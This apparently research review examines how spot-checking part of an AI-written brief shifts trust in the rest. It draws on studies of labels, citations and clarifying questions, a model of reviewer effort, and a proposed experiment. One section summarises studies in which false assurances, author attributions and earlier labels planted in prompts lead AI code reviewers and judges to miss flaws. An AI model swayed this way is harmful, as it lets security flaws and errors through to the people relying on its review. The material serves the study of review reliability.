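The reviewer who checked 5 of the 20 claims and found one wrong could mark only the error, mark only the 4 claims that passed, or label every claim "correct", "wrong" or "not checked". The table shows what a reader with a Beta(9, 1) prior would conclude from a natural misreading of each display, and what the checks justify.

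| Display | Natural misreading | Average accuracy of the remaining claims: reader's estimate / warranted | Chance that they are all right: reader's estimate / warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the error marked (19 remain) | The reviewer checked all 20 | 100% / 89% | 100% / 22% |
| Only the 4 correct claims marked (16 remain) | The reviewer checked only those 4 | 93% / 81% | 45% / 0% |
| Every claim marked (15 "not checked") | None | 87% / 87% | 22% / 22% |

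Marking only the correct claims is misleading because the known error is left blank, like a claim that nobody checked. A considerate reviewer would probably correct the error first, but if they then mark that claim as correct too, the reader sees 5 correct claims and puts the chance that the other 15 are all correct at 48%, when it is still 22%. The correction improves the brief but removes the evidence that the process behind it produced an error. Software that silently deletes doubtful statements has the same drawback.

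Only the third display lets readers do the right calculation without guessing how much the reviewer checked. The closest test is the group that saw both FALSE and TRUE stamps, where the implied truth effect disappeared. But that group saw unchecked headlines with no stamp, and about one participant in six still took the blank to mean that a headline had passed. An explicit "not checked" label should make that mistake less likely, although none of these experiments tried one.

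A mark on every claim might also spread attention more evenly. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 30 people viewing portraits and found that they looked more often, but more briefly, at labelled faces than at unlabelled ones. They argue for labelling human-made images as well as AI-generated ones. The drawback in the brief is that a manager might discard sound claims because they are marked "not checked", much as people were less willing to share true headlines without a stamp once other headlines carried a TRUE stamp.

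## What happens when one AI answer mixes right and wrong parts?

In the experiments on warnings and labels, each headline or picture came from a different author, but an AI-written brief has only one, and readers often accept or reject its parts together. A few experiments have given people AI answers with some parts right and others wrong.

### An assistant that asks first

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied AI assistants that ask the user questions before answering. Their 180 participants each worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or buying a car. Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with a choice left to the user. In the smart lock task, for example, one part required installation within a week but let the user choose whether to fit the lock themselves or have someone else do it.

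The assistant's answers were about 200 words long, with one paragraph for each part. Each participant saw one answer that met every requirement and two that each broke one requirement. The requirements stayed on the screen, so they could catch the errors without opening any sources.

Half of the participants got their answers straight away. For the other half, the assistant first asked about their preferences on two of the three parts and followed them. One of this group's two flawed answers broke a requirement in a part the assistant had asked about. For example, it might recommend a lock that the user could fit themselves, as they had wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive. The other broke a requirement in the third part, which the assistant had not asked about.

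| | No questions | Questions, error in the part not asked about | Questions, error in a part asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the flawed answer unchanged | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| Kept the flawed paragraph | 57% | 59% | 72% |
| Named the error in a written request | 38% | 37% | 23% |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed the error | 50% | 43% | 37% |

The differences between the last two columns are statistically clear in the first three rows. People who had answered questions were more likely to accept an error in a part they had discussed with the assistant, and less likely to name it. The difference in how many said they had noticed the error could be due to chance.

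If getting two preferences right had made people trust the third part more, they should have accepted more errors there than people who got no questions. The first two columns differ by only 4 points for whole answers and 2 points for paragraphs, which is too little to distinguish from chance in groups of this size. The extra acceptance of errors seems to have been confined to the parts the assistant had asked about. The experiment gives no sign of a large spillover to the third part, but it could have missed a modest one.

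### Less time, but the same stated trust

The questions did shorten people's review of the answer as a whole. Those who had answered questions spent 55 seconds on it on average, compared with 81 seconds for those who hadn't. The gap was similar when the answer contained no errors. People who had answered questions also reported less need to double-check. Some of the time saved may reflect familiarity, since they had already thought about two of the three parts.

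Review time did not differ between answers with an error in a part the assistant had asked about and answers with an error elsewhere. But Zheng and colleagues timed only the whole answer, so a reader could have skimmed the two familiar paragraphs and read the third closely without changing the total. Radiologists in an earlier experiment similarly moved their time from one part of a scan to another.

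General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between people who got questions and people who didn't. But those who got questions felt better understood, were more satisfied and accepted more answers unchanged, including correct ones (76% compared with 61%). The trust questionnaire alone would not have shown these differences. Of the people who got questions, 81% agreed that the questions had made them trust the answer more, so people's accounts of what changed their trust can also differ from the results of a comparison between groups.

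People sometimes kept errors they had noticed or suspected. They kept the flawed paragraph in 24% of cases where they later said they had noticed the specific problem, and in 90% of cases where they said they had only suspected something. They answered after the researchers had explained the errors, so some may have overstated what they had noticed.

### Why a satisfied preference is not a passed check

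A user who wants to fit a lock themselves may read a paragraph recommending one they can fit. They compare the answer with something they know and find that it matches, which resembles a passed check. Because the comparison is quick and its result is correct, the user may feel that the question of installation is settled. Zheng and colleagues call this feeling "perceived task resolution".

But the match is not evidence about the deadline. The researchers wrote the flawed paragraphs to follow the user's preferences as faithfully as the sound ones. A match was therefore equally likely whether or not the paragraph met the requirement, so by Bayes' rule it should not have changed anyone's belief about the requirement. The reviewer of the brief is in the same position if the brief's author knew in advance which 5 claims the reviewer would check.

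Outside the experiment, a match with the user's preference might be weak evidence of quality, because an assistant that ignores what a user has just said may well ignore requirements too. But an assistant will usually follow a preference it has just asked for, so a match provides little evidence that it will also meet the requirements.

The match justified no extra trust, so the 13-point gap between keeping 72% and 59% of flawed paragraphs looks like a sign of too much trust. But people may keep a paragraph without believing it. They may also have questioned the third paragraph because it followed a randomly chosen option, which they might not have liked.

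That reason cannot easily explain the gap between the 60% and 43% acceptance rates for whole answers. Both kinds of flawed answer contained two paragraphs that followed the user's preferences and one that followed a random option, so someone who disliked the random option had the same reason to reject either. People were also more confident about using the answer unchanged when the error was in a part the assistant had asked about (67 out of 100, compared with 60). The experiment cannot show whether this was because they had been asked or because they saw their own choice in the text.

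A reviewer of the brief could make a similar mistake within a single claim. If claim 14 gives a figure and a cause for it, the reviewer might find the figure in the source, consider the whole claim checked and never check the cause.

### Checking an answer step by step

One remedy might be to make people judge each part separately. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 people and ten factual claims, each made up of three facts. One claim, for example, was true only if a trade agreement was a treaty, its purpose was to extend the trading system to services, and every member of the World Trade Organization had joined it. Participants judged each claim using passages from Wikipedia, then saw an AI system's verdict and could change their answer. The AI was right about seven of the ten claims.

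One group saw only the AI's verdict. A second group also saw its answer for each of the three facts. A third group judged the three facts before seeing the AI's answers and verdict. A fourth did the same and also rated how useful each passage was. The percentages below are averages of the results for individual claims. The last column covers two false claims that the AI called true because it got one of the three facts wrong.

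| Group | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Rejected the two claims with one wrong fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 86% | 66% | 34% |
| Verdict and the AI's answer for each fact | 86% | 76% | 29% |
| Judged each fact first | 80% | 66% | 44% |
| Judged each fact and rated the passages | 74% | 68% | 34% |

People seem to have found the AI's wrong verdicts more convincing when they saw its answer for each fact without first judging the facts themselves. When their own first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, people who saw only the verdict kept their answer 73% of the time, compared with 47% of the time for people who also saw the AI's answer for each fact. Two correct facts in a list of three may make the third look sounder than it is. But a longer explanation may also be more persuasive in general, and this experiment cannot separate the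 two effects.

People who judged each fact first did best on the two claims with one wrong fact, though two claims are too few to support a firm conclusion. They were also more likely to reject the AI's verdict when it was right. The two groups that judged the facts got 73% of those judgments right, and a mistake about one fact could lead people to reject a sound claim. Rating the passages as well made the task more mentally demanding and lowered overall accuracy to 62%, compared with 66% for people who judged only the facts. People who saw only the verdict were 71% accurate.

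He and colleagues report that showing the AI's answers significantly raised overall agreement with it, from 80% to 83%, but their table of comparisons does not list this difference as significant. The evidence that people gave up correct answers is stronger. General trust in the AI again did not clearly differ between the groups.

The experiment offers only limited evidence about spot checks, because everyone who judged any of the facts judged all three. To measure spillover, He and colleagues would have needed a group that judged one fact and then decided how far to trust the AI on the other two.

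### Explanations and trust in the author

An explanation can raise trust in a system that did not write it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge 15 answers that an AI had drawn from three news articles about wildlife conservation. The answers gave details such as where a study took place and what it found, and about 30% of them were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three relevant paragraphs from it, and a third had a written explanation for each answer. The researchers told the third group that a different AI had checked each answer and would explain why it was or wasn't correct. In fact, they had instructed a language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones.

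People given the explanations rated their trust in the AI that wrote the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people given the article and 4.3 for people given the paragraphs. They trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs. The explanations therefore raised trust in the AI that wrote the answers, even though participants thought something else had written the explanations.

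People also behaved differently, accepting 87% of the answers when they had explanations, 72% with the article and 65% with the paragraphs. Given the accuracy figures, these rates imply that people caught about 40% of the wrong answers with explanations, 74% with the article and 81% with the paragraphs.

The answers were equally accurate in all three groups, so the accuracy of the AI that wrote them did not warrant the extra trust. Still, participants were not wholly unreasonable, because agreement from a second, independent AI would be real evidence, and they had no way to know about the instruction to justify each answer. They may also have trusted the first AI more because they had accepted more of its answers. Someone who has judged 13 out of 15 answers to be correct will naturally conclude that the AI that wrote them is reliable.

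The harm was mostly in more complex answers, which summarised a finding or listed several items. For simple answers, such as the location of a study, the kind of help made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants rated the AI only once, at the end, so Irons and colleagues could not tell whether participants trusted its summaries more than the study locations it gave.

Sources may be more useful than explanations for judging an AI's answers. Zheng and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim, Vaughan, Liao and others (2025) in which explanations could increase people's reliance on the answers, while sources helped them reject wrong ones. Both could also make people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

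### What a citation confirms

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, even random citations raised trust in a chatbot's answers, but five citations raised it no more than one did. This suggests that people responded to the presence of a source rather than the amount of support, as one would expect if few of them looked at the sources.

People who moved the mouse over a citation saw only a web address, not the page itself. When they checked random citations this way, they rated their trust in the answers at 7.55 out of 10 on average, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Checking may have removed the trust that random citations otherwise added, or the people who checked may already have had doubts.

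Opening a cited page is not enough to show that it supports a claim. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written reports on Chinese law, checks three things about each citation: whether the source exists, whether the report describes it faithfully, and whether it supports the particular claim. A report can cite a real law but leave out a condition that limits it. It can also describe a law correctly and then use it to support a broader claim than the law allows. A plausible web address is, at most, some evidence that the source exists. A reader who treats the claim as supported because of that address is trusting the other two parts without having checked them.

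Chat systems do little to encourage users to check more closely. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) examined 1,517 references in nine such systems and concluded that their designs often reduce references to static decoration.

More detailed evidence can lower people's trust in an AI without changing how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that splits an AI's answer about scientific papers into separate claims and links each one to evidence in the source documents. People trusted the AI less with this interface than with ordinary citations, but they relied on the AI just as much. They found the display cluttered, and the study's time limit may have kept them from acting on their doubts.

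*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that how much people checked an AI's answer also depended on whether the system showed its uncertainty for individual words, for stated relationships or for the whole answer. The display that produced more agreement with the AI was not the one that led to less checking, so agreement alone would have been a poor measure of how much people checked.

### People who keep the parts apart

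Some people judge the parts of an AI's output separately. The users in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* trusted a fact-checking tool's text but not its faulty charts. Besides an automatic checker, the tool let its 22 users question a chatbot, search the data and build their own charts. After one wrong verdict from the automatic checker, a participant stopped trusting it altogether and didn't use it again that session, but kept using the rest of the tool, mainly to build charts.

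Fifteen of the 22 users also divided complex sentences into smaller claims. One remarked that "there are two claims within the claim". The users had a lot of experience reading charts, and their interface kept its functions visibly separate. The researchers had also asked them to think aloud, which may have made them more careful. A manager reading continuous prose would have fewer cues about where one part ends and another begins.

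Even these users had trouble when a sentence joined a correct part to a wrong one. The article they were checking correctly said that dramas had the highest average rating of any kind of film, but presented this as proof that audiences universally prefer serious stories. Most of the misjudgements in the study came from this claim. Across all the misleading claims, users agreed with the researchers' verdict in only 15 of 29 cases, and they labelled the claim as verified in most of the other 14.

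Users could easily confirm the statistic in the data, and doing so may have made the conclusion seem confirmed too. But the automatic checker made similar mistakes, so some users may have just followed it.

Much as with the smart lock, people confirmed one thing about a part and seem to have overlooked something else in the same part. Evidence that trust spreads from one part of an answer to another is weaker. Biswas and colleagues found a small carryover between separate tasks with the same assistant, and Zheng and colleagues' results show no clear carryover between paragraphs. But people in the Zheng experiment had not checked any paragraph against a source, and doing so might have a stronger effect.

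### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to check particular parts of an AI output and then measured their trust in the rest. Zheng and colleagues varied where the errors were but did not assign anyone a part to check. A study by He and colleagues had people check every part or none, and one by Ding and colleagues let people choose. The experiment described here would fill this gap.

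Each reviewer gets a brief with 10 figures and 10 causal claims, all with sources. Before starting, reviewers learn that the briefs imitate two AI systems, a careful one that gets 95% of its claims right and a hasty one that gets 80% right. The experimenter starts with correct claims and plants errors at random to match these rates. For half of the reviewers, one coin toss decides which system the whole brief imitates. For the other half, one toss decides this for the figures and a separate toss decides it for the causal claims. Reviewers know which arrangement applies to them, but not how the coins landed.

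A computer picks 5 of the 10 figures at random for each reviewer to check. If a brief contains one wrong figure, about half of its reviewers will find an error and half won't, while all of them face the same 10 causal claims. In half of the briefs, reviewers check causal claims instead, and the figures become the targets. Reviewers then fall into four arms.

| Arm | What reviewers do first | What they learn about the brief |
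|---|---|---|
| Check | Open 5 sources, judge the claims, then see the correct verdicts | The results for 5 claims |
| Report | Read the verdicts on the same 5 claims without opening the sources | The results for 5 claims |
| Other work | Check 5 claims in an unrelated brief | Nothing |
| No check | Go straight to the target claims | Nothing |

If trust rises equally in the first two arms, the cause is how people interpret the results. If it rises more among those who did the checking, the act of checking matters too. If people in the "other work" arm catch fewer errors, that would point to fatigue. Everyone gets the same time for the target claims, so the check can't make anyone miss errors by using up their time.

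Before and after the first stage, reviewers estimate the chance that each target claim is correct and the chance that all 10 are. A payment rule rewards honest estimates. Reviewers then read the target claims, with the sources available, while software records how long they spend on each claim and which sources they open. They mark any errors they find and either accept the brief or send it back. Estimating probabilities might make people more careful, so a random half of the reviewers skip those questions.

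Suppose a single coin toss decides whether a brief imitates the careful system or the hasty one, and a reviewer checks five figures and finds them all correct. The careful system would pass this check with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, and the hasty one with probability 0.80⁵, or about 0.33. The chance that the brief imitates the careful system rises from 50% to about 70%, and the expected accuracy of a causal claim rises to 0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 80%, or about 90.5%. The other benchmark values are calculated in the same way.

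| What the reviewer knows | Expected accuracy of each causal claim | Chance that all 10 are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 87.5% | 35% |
| 5 of 5 figures correct, single toss | 90.5% | 45% |
| 4 of 5 figures correct, single toss | 85.0% | 27% |
| Any result for the figures, separate tosses | 87.5% | 35% |

The last row is the most useful. When separate tosses decide the two halves of the brief, correct figures are no evidence that the causal claims are correct, and reviewers have no good reason to expect the two kinds of claim to share causes of error. Any rise in trust in the causal claims after seeing 5 correct figures is therefore over-crediting. Reviewers would need practice rounds and a short test, because someone who misunderstood the tosses would look the same in the results as someone who over-credits. The setup is also less realistic, since people who review real briefs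 aren't told how the errors arose.

An experiment on this question must plant errors that reviewers can find but often miss. In a pilot study, Zheng and colleagues gave 21 people one answer that broke a requirement and another that contradicted its source. Six identified the broken requirement, and only one identified the contradiction. If hardly anyone finds the errors to begin with, the experiment cannot show that checking makes people miss more of them.

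One error may also make another harder to detect. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested whether AI systems could detect errors planted in scientific papers, with four errors in each copy. The systems were 4.9 percentage points less likely to detect an error when the worst of the other three was blatant than when it was merely clear, but the uncertainty range, from a fall of 11.8 points to a rise of 1.2, includes no effect. Because every copy contained four errors, the test could not show whether the mere presence of other errors mattered. Testing each error in its own copy would have required 12 copies of each paper instead of three, which the researchers decided against because of the cost.

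In the proposed experiment, about 29% of briefs would have exactly one error among the 10 target claims, and these would give the cleanest measure of detection. If each reviewer checked four briefs, with new coin tosses for each, they would see about one such brief on average.

**The number of reviewers.** If changes in belief vary between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, each arm would need about 390 reviewers to give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two arms at the usual 5% threshold. About the same number would be enough to detect a fall in error detection from 58% to 48%, if each reviewer met one error. The four arms would therefore need nearly 1,600 people, and more for a precise comparison between the single and separate tosses. Zheng and colleagues had 90 people in each of their two groups. That was enough to find a 14-point difference in how many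 answers people accepted unchanged, but groups of that size would probably be too small to detect a 3-point change in belief.

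## How does misplaced trust turn into missed errors?

A reviewer who trusts an unchecked claim too much can let an error through in two ways. They may never open the claim's source (the effort route), or they may read the passage in it that contradicts the claim and keep the claim anyway (the acceptance route).

The chance that a reviewer catches a wrong claim is the chance that they open its source, multiplied by the chance that they reject the claim after reading the source. Someone who opens 80% of the sources and rejects 90% of the wrong claims they check will catch 72% of the errors. If misplaced trust halves the number of sources they open, they will catch 36%. If it instead lowers the share of wrong claims they reject to 70%, they will catch 56%. Extra review time could help a reviewer who opens too few sources, but it would do little for one who reads the sources and still accepts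 wrong claims.

### Control rooms and prescriptions

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguished two ways operators can be misled by an aid that diagnoses faults in a control room. They may follow a wrong diagnosis without checking it, or they may see readings that contradict it and trust the aid over the readings. The experiments suggested a third, in which operators look at the contradictory reading without taking it in, much as radiologists can look straight at an abnormality and miss it.

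Earlier experiments by Bahner and colleagues, which Manzey and colleagues describe, mostly suggest that people miss errors because trust leads them to check less. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that named the cause of each fault. When the aid named the wrong cause, between 21% and 75% of participants followed it, depending on the experiment. They had generally not verified its diagnoses properly, and only a minority made this mistake after checking all the readings they needed. People who had never seen the aid fail during training were more likely to skip the checks. A reviewer who finds the first 5 claims correct has had a similar, though much shorter, experience.

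Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, found signs of both routes among 120 medical students using a simulated prescribing system. In each scenario, one of the requested drugs was unsafe for the patient, and the students could open a reference that showed why. Some scenarios had no automatic alerts. In others, the alerts missed the unsafe drug and flagged a safe one. Fewer students opened the reference for the unsafe drug when they had the faulty alerts, and those who didn't open it were more likely to prescribe the drug.

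Some students missed the error despite opening the reference that showed it (46% with the faulty alerts, compared with 35% without alerts). This suggests that the alerts also affected whether students accepted the error after opening the reference, but the paper reports no test of the difference, and students chose whether to look. With faulty alerts, students who opened any references spent 27% of their time reading them, compared with 34% without alerts. Some students who seem to have accepted an error may therefore have only skimmed the page.

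Time measurements can also suggest acceptance. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people accepted more errors in parts they had discussed with the assistant, and total review time did not differ.

### How long a reviewer should keep checking

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models the effort route with mathematics that the US Navy first used to plan searches at sea. A reviewer receives a draft and decides how many minutes to spend checking it. The model uses five quantities:

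- **q** is the chance that the draft contains a defect, meaning an error serious enough to send back.
- **V** is the number of minutes the reviewer spends checking.
- **κ** (kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find a defect that is there.
- **R** is the number of minutes it takes to repair a defect.
- **c** is the number of minutes an escaped defect costs somebody later, and is larger than R.

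The model assumes that a draft has at most one defect that matters and that a repaired draft is sound. The reviewer chooses V in advance to minimise the total expected minutes, including the later cost, and keeps reading for all of that time. They search steadily, with no idea where the defect might be, so their chance of finding it in the next minute doesn't depend on how long they have already looked. The chance of finding a defect within V minutes is then:

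**1 − exp(−V/κ)**

If κ is 5 minutes, the reviewer has found 63% of defects after 5 minutes, 86% after 10 and 95% after 15. The reviewer finds fewer new defects with each extra minute.

Finding a defect saves c − R minutes. After V minutes of checking, another minute is therefore worth q × (c − R) × exp(−V/κ) / κ minutes. The reviewer should stop when this value falls to 1, because the extra minute then costs as much as it saves. Solving for V gives the best checking time:

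**V\* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)**

Checking is not worth the time below a certain error rate, q†. If a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped defect takes up 600, q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. It would take 352 checked drafts without a defect to show with 95% confidence that a system's error rate was that low.

A reviewer who knows q and follows this rule lets defects through at a rate of q × exp(−V\*/κ), which equals q† whenever q is above q†. The reviewer checks worse drafts for longer and ends up with the same rate of escaped errors. A better AI system therefore saves this reviewer time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until the system's error rate falls below q†.

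### What a wrong belief costs

A reviewer who underestimates the error rate q by a factor of m believes it is q/m. With κ at 5 minutes and m at 10, a reviewer might believe that 3% of drafts are defective when 30% are.

| | Believes 30% (correct) | Believes 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Checking time | 17.8 min | 6.3 min |
| Expected repair time | 2.9 min | 2.2 min |
| Drafts that keep a defect | 0.85% | 8.5% |
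| Expected later cost of escaped defects | 5.1 min | 50.8 min |
| Total expected cost | 25.8 min | 59.3 min |

The reviewer who trusts too much finishes about 12 minutes sooner, but each draft costs 33.5 minutes more overall. The general formula for this loss is:

**κ(m − 1 − ln m)**

Here the loss is 5 × (10 − 1 − 2.303), or about 33.5 minutes. The extra escaped defects add κ(m − 1) minutes, after subtracting the repair time they would have needed, and the shorter check saves κ ln m. The formula applies when q is above m × q†, which is 8.5% here. Below that, the reviewer doesn't check at all and the loss is smaller. Overestimating the error rate by a factor of ten loses only about 7 minutes, so too little trust wastes less time than too much.

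Small misjudgements do very little harm in this model. The reviewer who checked only easy figures put the chance of an error among the other 15 claims at 52%, when it was 78%. That makes m 1.5, and the loss is about half a minute, although the share of drafts that keep a defect rises by half, from 0.85% to 1.3%. The loss is small because the last minutes of a well-planned check catch barely enough errors to justify the time. These figures are rough because the model doesn't allow for several errors in the brief. They do suggest that this much misplaced trust after a spot check would cause little harm if reviewers adjusted their effort gradually.

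The exact formulas depend on the steady search. But Lijo proves that no matter how the chance of finding a defect grows with time, a reviewer who believes the error rate is lower will check for no longer than one who believes it is higher, and will let through at least as many defects.

The model leaves out the acceptance route, because its reviewer repairs every defect they find. If the reviewer instead recognises only a share a of the defects they come across, the escape rate becomes q† + (1 − a)q, provided checking is still worthwhile. When the reviewer recognises 60% of them and 30% of drafts are defective, almost 13% of drafts keep a defect, even with the best checking time. A more accurate AI system would then make the finished work more accurate, because the reviewer would have fewer chances to accept an error.

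### An AI reviewer with the wrong error rate

Lijo tested the model on AI reviewers, each a separate session of Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each reviewer received a brief with nine figures, covering revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter or a number with two digits swapped. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking the whole brief took nine lookups. The prompt specified that each lookup took 3 minutes and that a missed error would waste 10 hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it saved time on average compared with no check when the chance of an error was above 27/600, or 4.5%.

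When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewers checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of the reviews they made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, three-quarters of them checked nothing, and at 10% and above, all of them checked everything.

In the main comparison, 12 of 40 briefs (30%) contained an error. Reviewers received the same briefs but different information about the error rate.

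| Error rate in the prompt | Average lookups | Wrong figures corrected | Briefs that kept a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (true) | about 9 | 12 of 12 | 0% |
| 3% | 1.85 | 3 of 12 | 22.5% |
| 3%, with an instruction to treat the track record as unverified | 2.05 | 5 of 12 | 17.5% |

Reviewers with the false 3% figure made about 7 fewer lookups, and 29 of the 40 made none. All the harm came from reduced checking. Across the three groups, reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 cases where they opened a line that exposed it. In the 16 cases where they missed an error, they had not opened any such line.

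Skipping the check was a reasonable response to the false figure. At a 3% error rate, the expected time lost is 18 minutes for an unchecked brief and 27 for a full check. A single lookup would have been better still, lowering the expected loss to about 15 minutes, based on a separate test in which reviewers with one lookup caught 32% of planted errors.

The response to the warning is harder to defend. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the extra instruction, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified, but still calculated with it as if it were certain and checked nothing. A reviewer who doubts the figure should allow for the chance that the true rate is much higher. Even a 6% chance that it was 30% would have made a full check better than none.

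The experiment covers one reviewer model, and the costs in the prompt made it almost obvious when to stop checking. Lijo planted the errors, and the AI system that drafted other briefs for the study made none in 140 attempts, so there were no natural errors to compare. A lookup also put the right number beside the wrong one, so the reviewer was unlikely to miss an error by the acceptance route. Deciding whether a source supports a causal claim is harder, and closer to what the medical students had to do.

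The reviewers' false belief also came from a stated track record, not from checking part of the brief. The experiment therefore shows how a false belief can affect checking, but not whether a spot check would create one. Finding no errors in 5 claims would seldom justify or produce a tenfold change in the error rate a reviewer expects. But a reviewer that checks everything or nothing could stop checking after a small change in belief if it was already close to stopping.

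### Reassurance in code review

When AI models review computer code, the reassurance can come from a note about one part of it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave AI models pairs of functions, one with a security flaw and one that programmers had fixed. The code came with notes written in the style of an automatic analysis tool. Some gave false reassurance that a missing safety check was present, and others gave a false warning that an existing check was missing. They compared each kind with true notes about the same operations.

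False assurances lowered detection of real flaws from 75% to 64% for one DeepSeek model. In a later round with seven other models, detection fell significantly in four, by 13 to 19 points. False warnings about the fixed code never significantly lowered accuracy, and sometimes raised it. Being told that a check was missing seems to have made the model look for it, while being told that it was there seems to have made it less likely to look. In its answers, the DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false warnings but only 28% of the false assurances.

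When Liu and Gao asked the same model to verify each note separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false warnings. So it could usually tell that an assurance was false when it had to check, which points to the effort route. The gap was wider when they counted whole functions. The model refuted every false assurance in 36 of 57 functions and every false warning in 48 of 57, so the assurances may also have been somewhat harder to refute.

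For an AI model, the two routes can be hard to tell apart, because its input already contains the whole function. In one test, Liu and Gao printed the line of code that contradicted a false note right beside the note, and detection did not improve. This failure resembles that of an operator who looks at a reading without taking it in.

Asking the models to be careful did not help reliably. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the functions where the researchers first tried it. On new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Checking the notes in a separate step and showing the reviewer which ones were false raised detection from 54% to 66% for the DeepSeek model. A second model gained about half as much, which could also be chance.

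An assurance about the whole code can have a larger effect than a note about one operation. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, asked six models to look for security flaws in 497 files, about half of which had one. Telling GPT-4o-mini that the file was free of that type of flaw cut its detection rate from 97.2% to 3.6%. The rate for Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, fell from 95.7% to 88.8%, a drop that was not statistically clear. In separate tests on working code-review tools, removing misleading descriptions of a code change restored detection in most cases.

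Even without the assurance, GPT-4o-mini was worse at detecting flaws than these figures suggest, because it also flagged 97% of the files that programmers had already fixed. With the assurance, it flagged 2% of them. The assurance made the model flag almost no files instead of nearly all of them, but barely changed how well it could tell fixed files from unfixed ones.

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, found the same pattern in eight models. To test the halo effect, they attributed identical code either to a principal security engineer formerly at Google or to a newly hired junior developer. Mistral Small 3's detection rate for flaws was 23.5 percentage points lower when the code was attributed to the engineer. About three-quarters of this gap came from a drop below its detection rate when no author was named. Its false alarms fell by about as much as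 its detections. Half the code in the set was flawed, and the models' flags were right only about half the time, whoever the author was.

A previous verdict of "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE" also shifted the results. LLaMA 3.3's detection rate was 41 points lower after "SAFE" than after "VULNERABLE", and its false alarm rate was 45 points lower. GPT 5.2 and Mistral Small 3 instead had detection rates about 9 points higher after "SAFE". These shifts look more like the acceptance route, because the models changed how readily they flagged code, whether or not it was flawed. But the models were close to guessing, so these results can't show whether reassurance also makes a competent reviewer read less carefully.

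### Earlier scores and labels

AI systems that grade other systems' work often see the result of an earlier grading. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this changes their judgement. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number or answer one has already seen. Eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with or without a note giving an earlier score. Seven models gave lower scores on average with the note, by up to 0.7 points. The earlier scores were all below 4 and were unrelated to the texts' quality, so in this test anchoring made the judges too harsh.

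A second test, with GPT-4.1, is closer to misplaced trust. The model sorted commercial messages into three categories of compliance with a company's rules, and people had already determined the right answers. For messages that an earlier system had labelled wrongly, GPT-4.1 chose the right label 22% of the time without seeing the earlier label and 11% of the time when the prompt included it. For another group of messages, the researchers added a made-up wrong label to the prompt. GPT-4.1 switched to the wrong label in 17 of the 167 cases it had got right without seeing one. The model received the same message with or without the label, so it had no source left to open. This fits the acceptance route, although nobody measured how thoroughly the model processed the message.

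This work has mixed results on whether warnings help, though Lijo cites it as a sign that they don't. An instruction to disregard earlier scores did not reduce their effect on the one text where Kapetanovic and colleagues tried it. The same kind of instruction did remove the average loss of accuracy in the test with made-up labels.

### Noticing an error without changing anything

A reviewer who doubts a claim still has to act on that doubt to correct an error. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) asked 12 experts to score 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, from 1 to 5. The experts then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each one, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, which gave 26 usable planted errors.

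The experts often noticed the planted errors. Their agreement with the AI's scores averaged 2.7 out of 5 for planted errors and 3.9 for correct scores. They clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. But they revised their own scores about as rarely when the AI's score was a planted error (21% of the time) as when it was correct (17%).

The experts gave their own scores before seeing the AI's, so an expert who spotted a wrong AI score and kept their own had rejected the error. The low rate of revision therefore does not mean that the errors got through. When experts did revise a score after seeing a planted error, they moved towards the error only 17% of the time.

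A wrong claim in an AI-written brief stays in unless the reviewer removes it. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, some people left a flawed paragraph in, though they later said they had noticed the problem.

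## What can a spot check establish about the parts nobody opened?

Even a reviewer who stays attentive and doesn't become too trusting after a spot check may know little about the claims they didn't open. Finding 5 claims correct doesn't prove that claim 14 is correct, but if the reviewer picked the 5 at random, they can estimate the maximum number of errors the whole brief is likely to contain.

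### The chance of missing every error

Suppose an output has n parts, D of them are wrong, and a reviewer checks k parts picked at random. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k parts from n, and C(n − D, k) of those avoid every error. The chance of finding no errors is therefore:

**C(n − D, k) / C(n, k)**

In the 20-claim brief with two errors, 8,568 of the 15,504 possible sets of 5 claims contain neither error, so a random check of 5 claims has about a 55% chance of finding nothing wrong. Multiplying 15/20 × 14/19, the chance that both errors are among the 15 unchecked claims, gives the same result.

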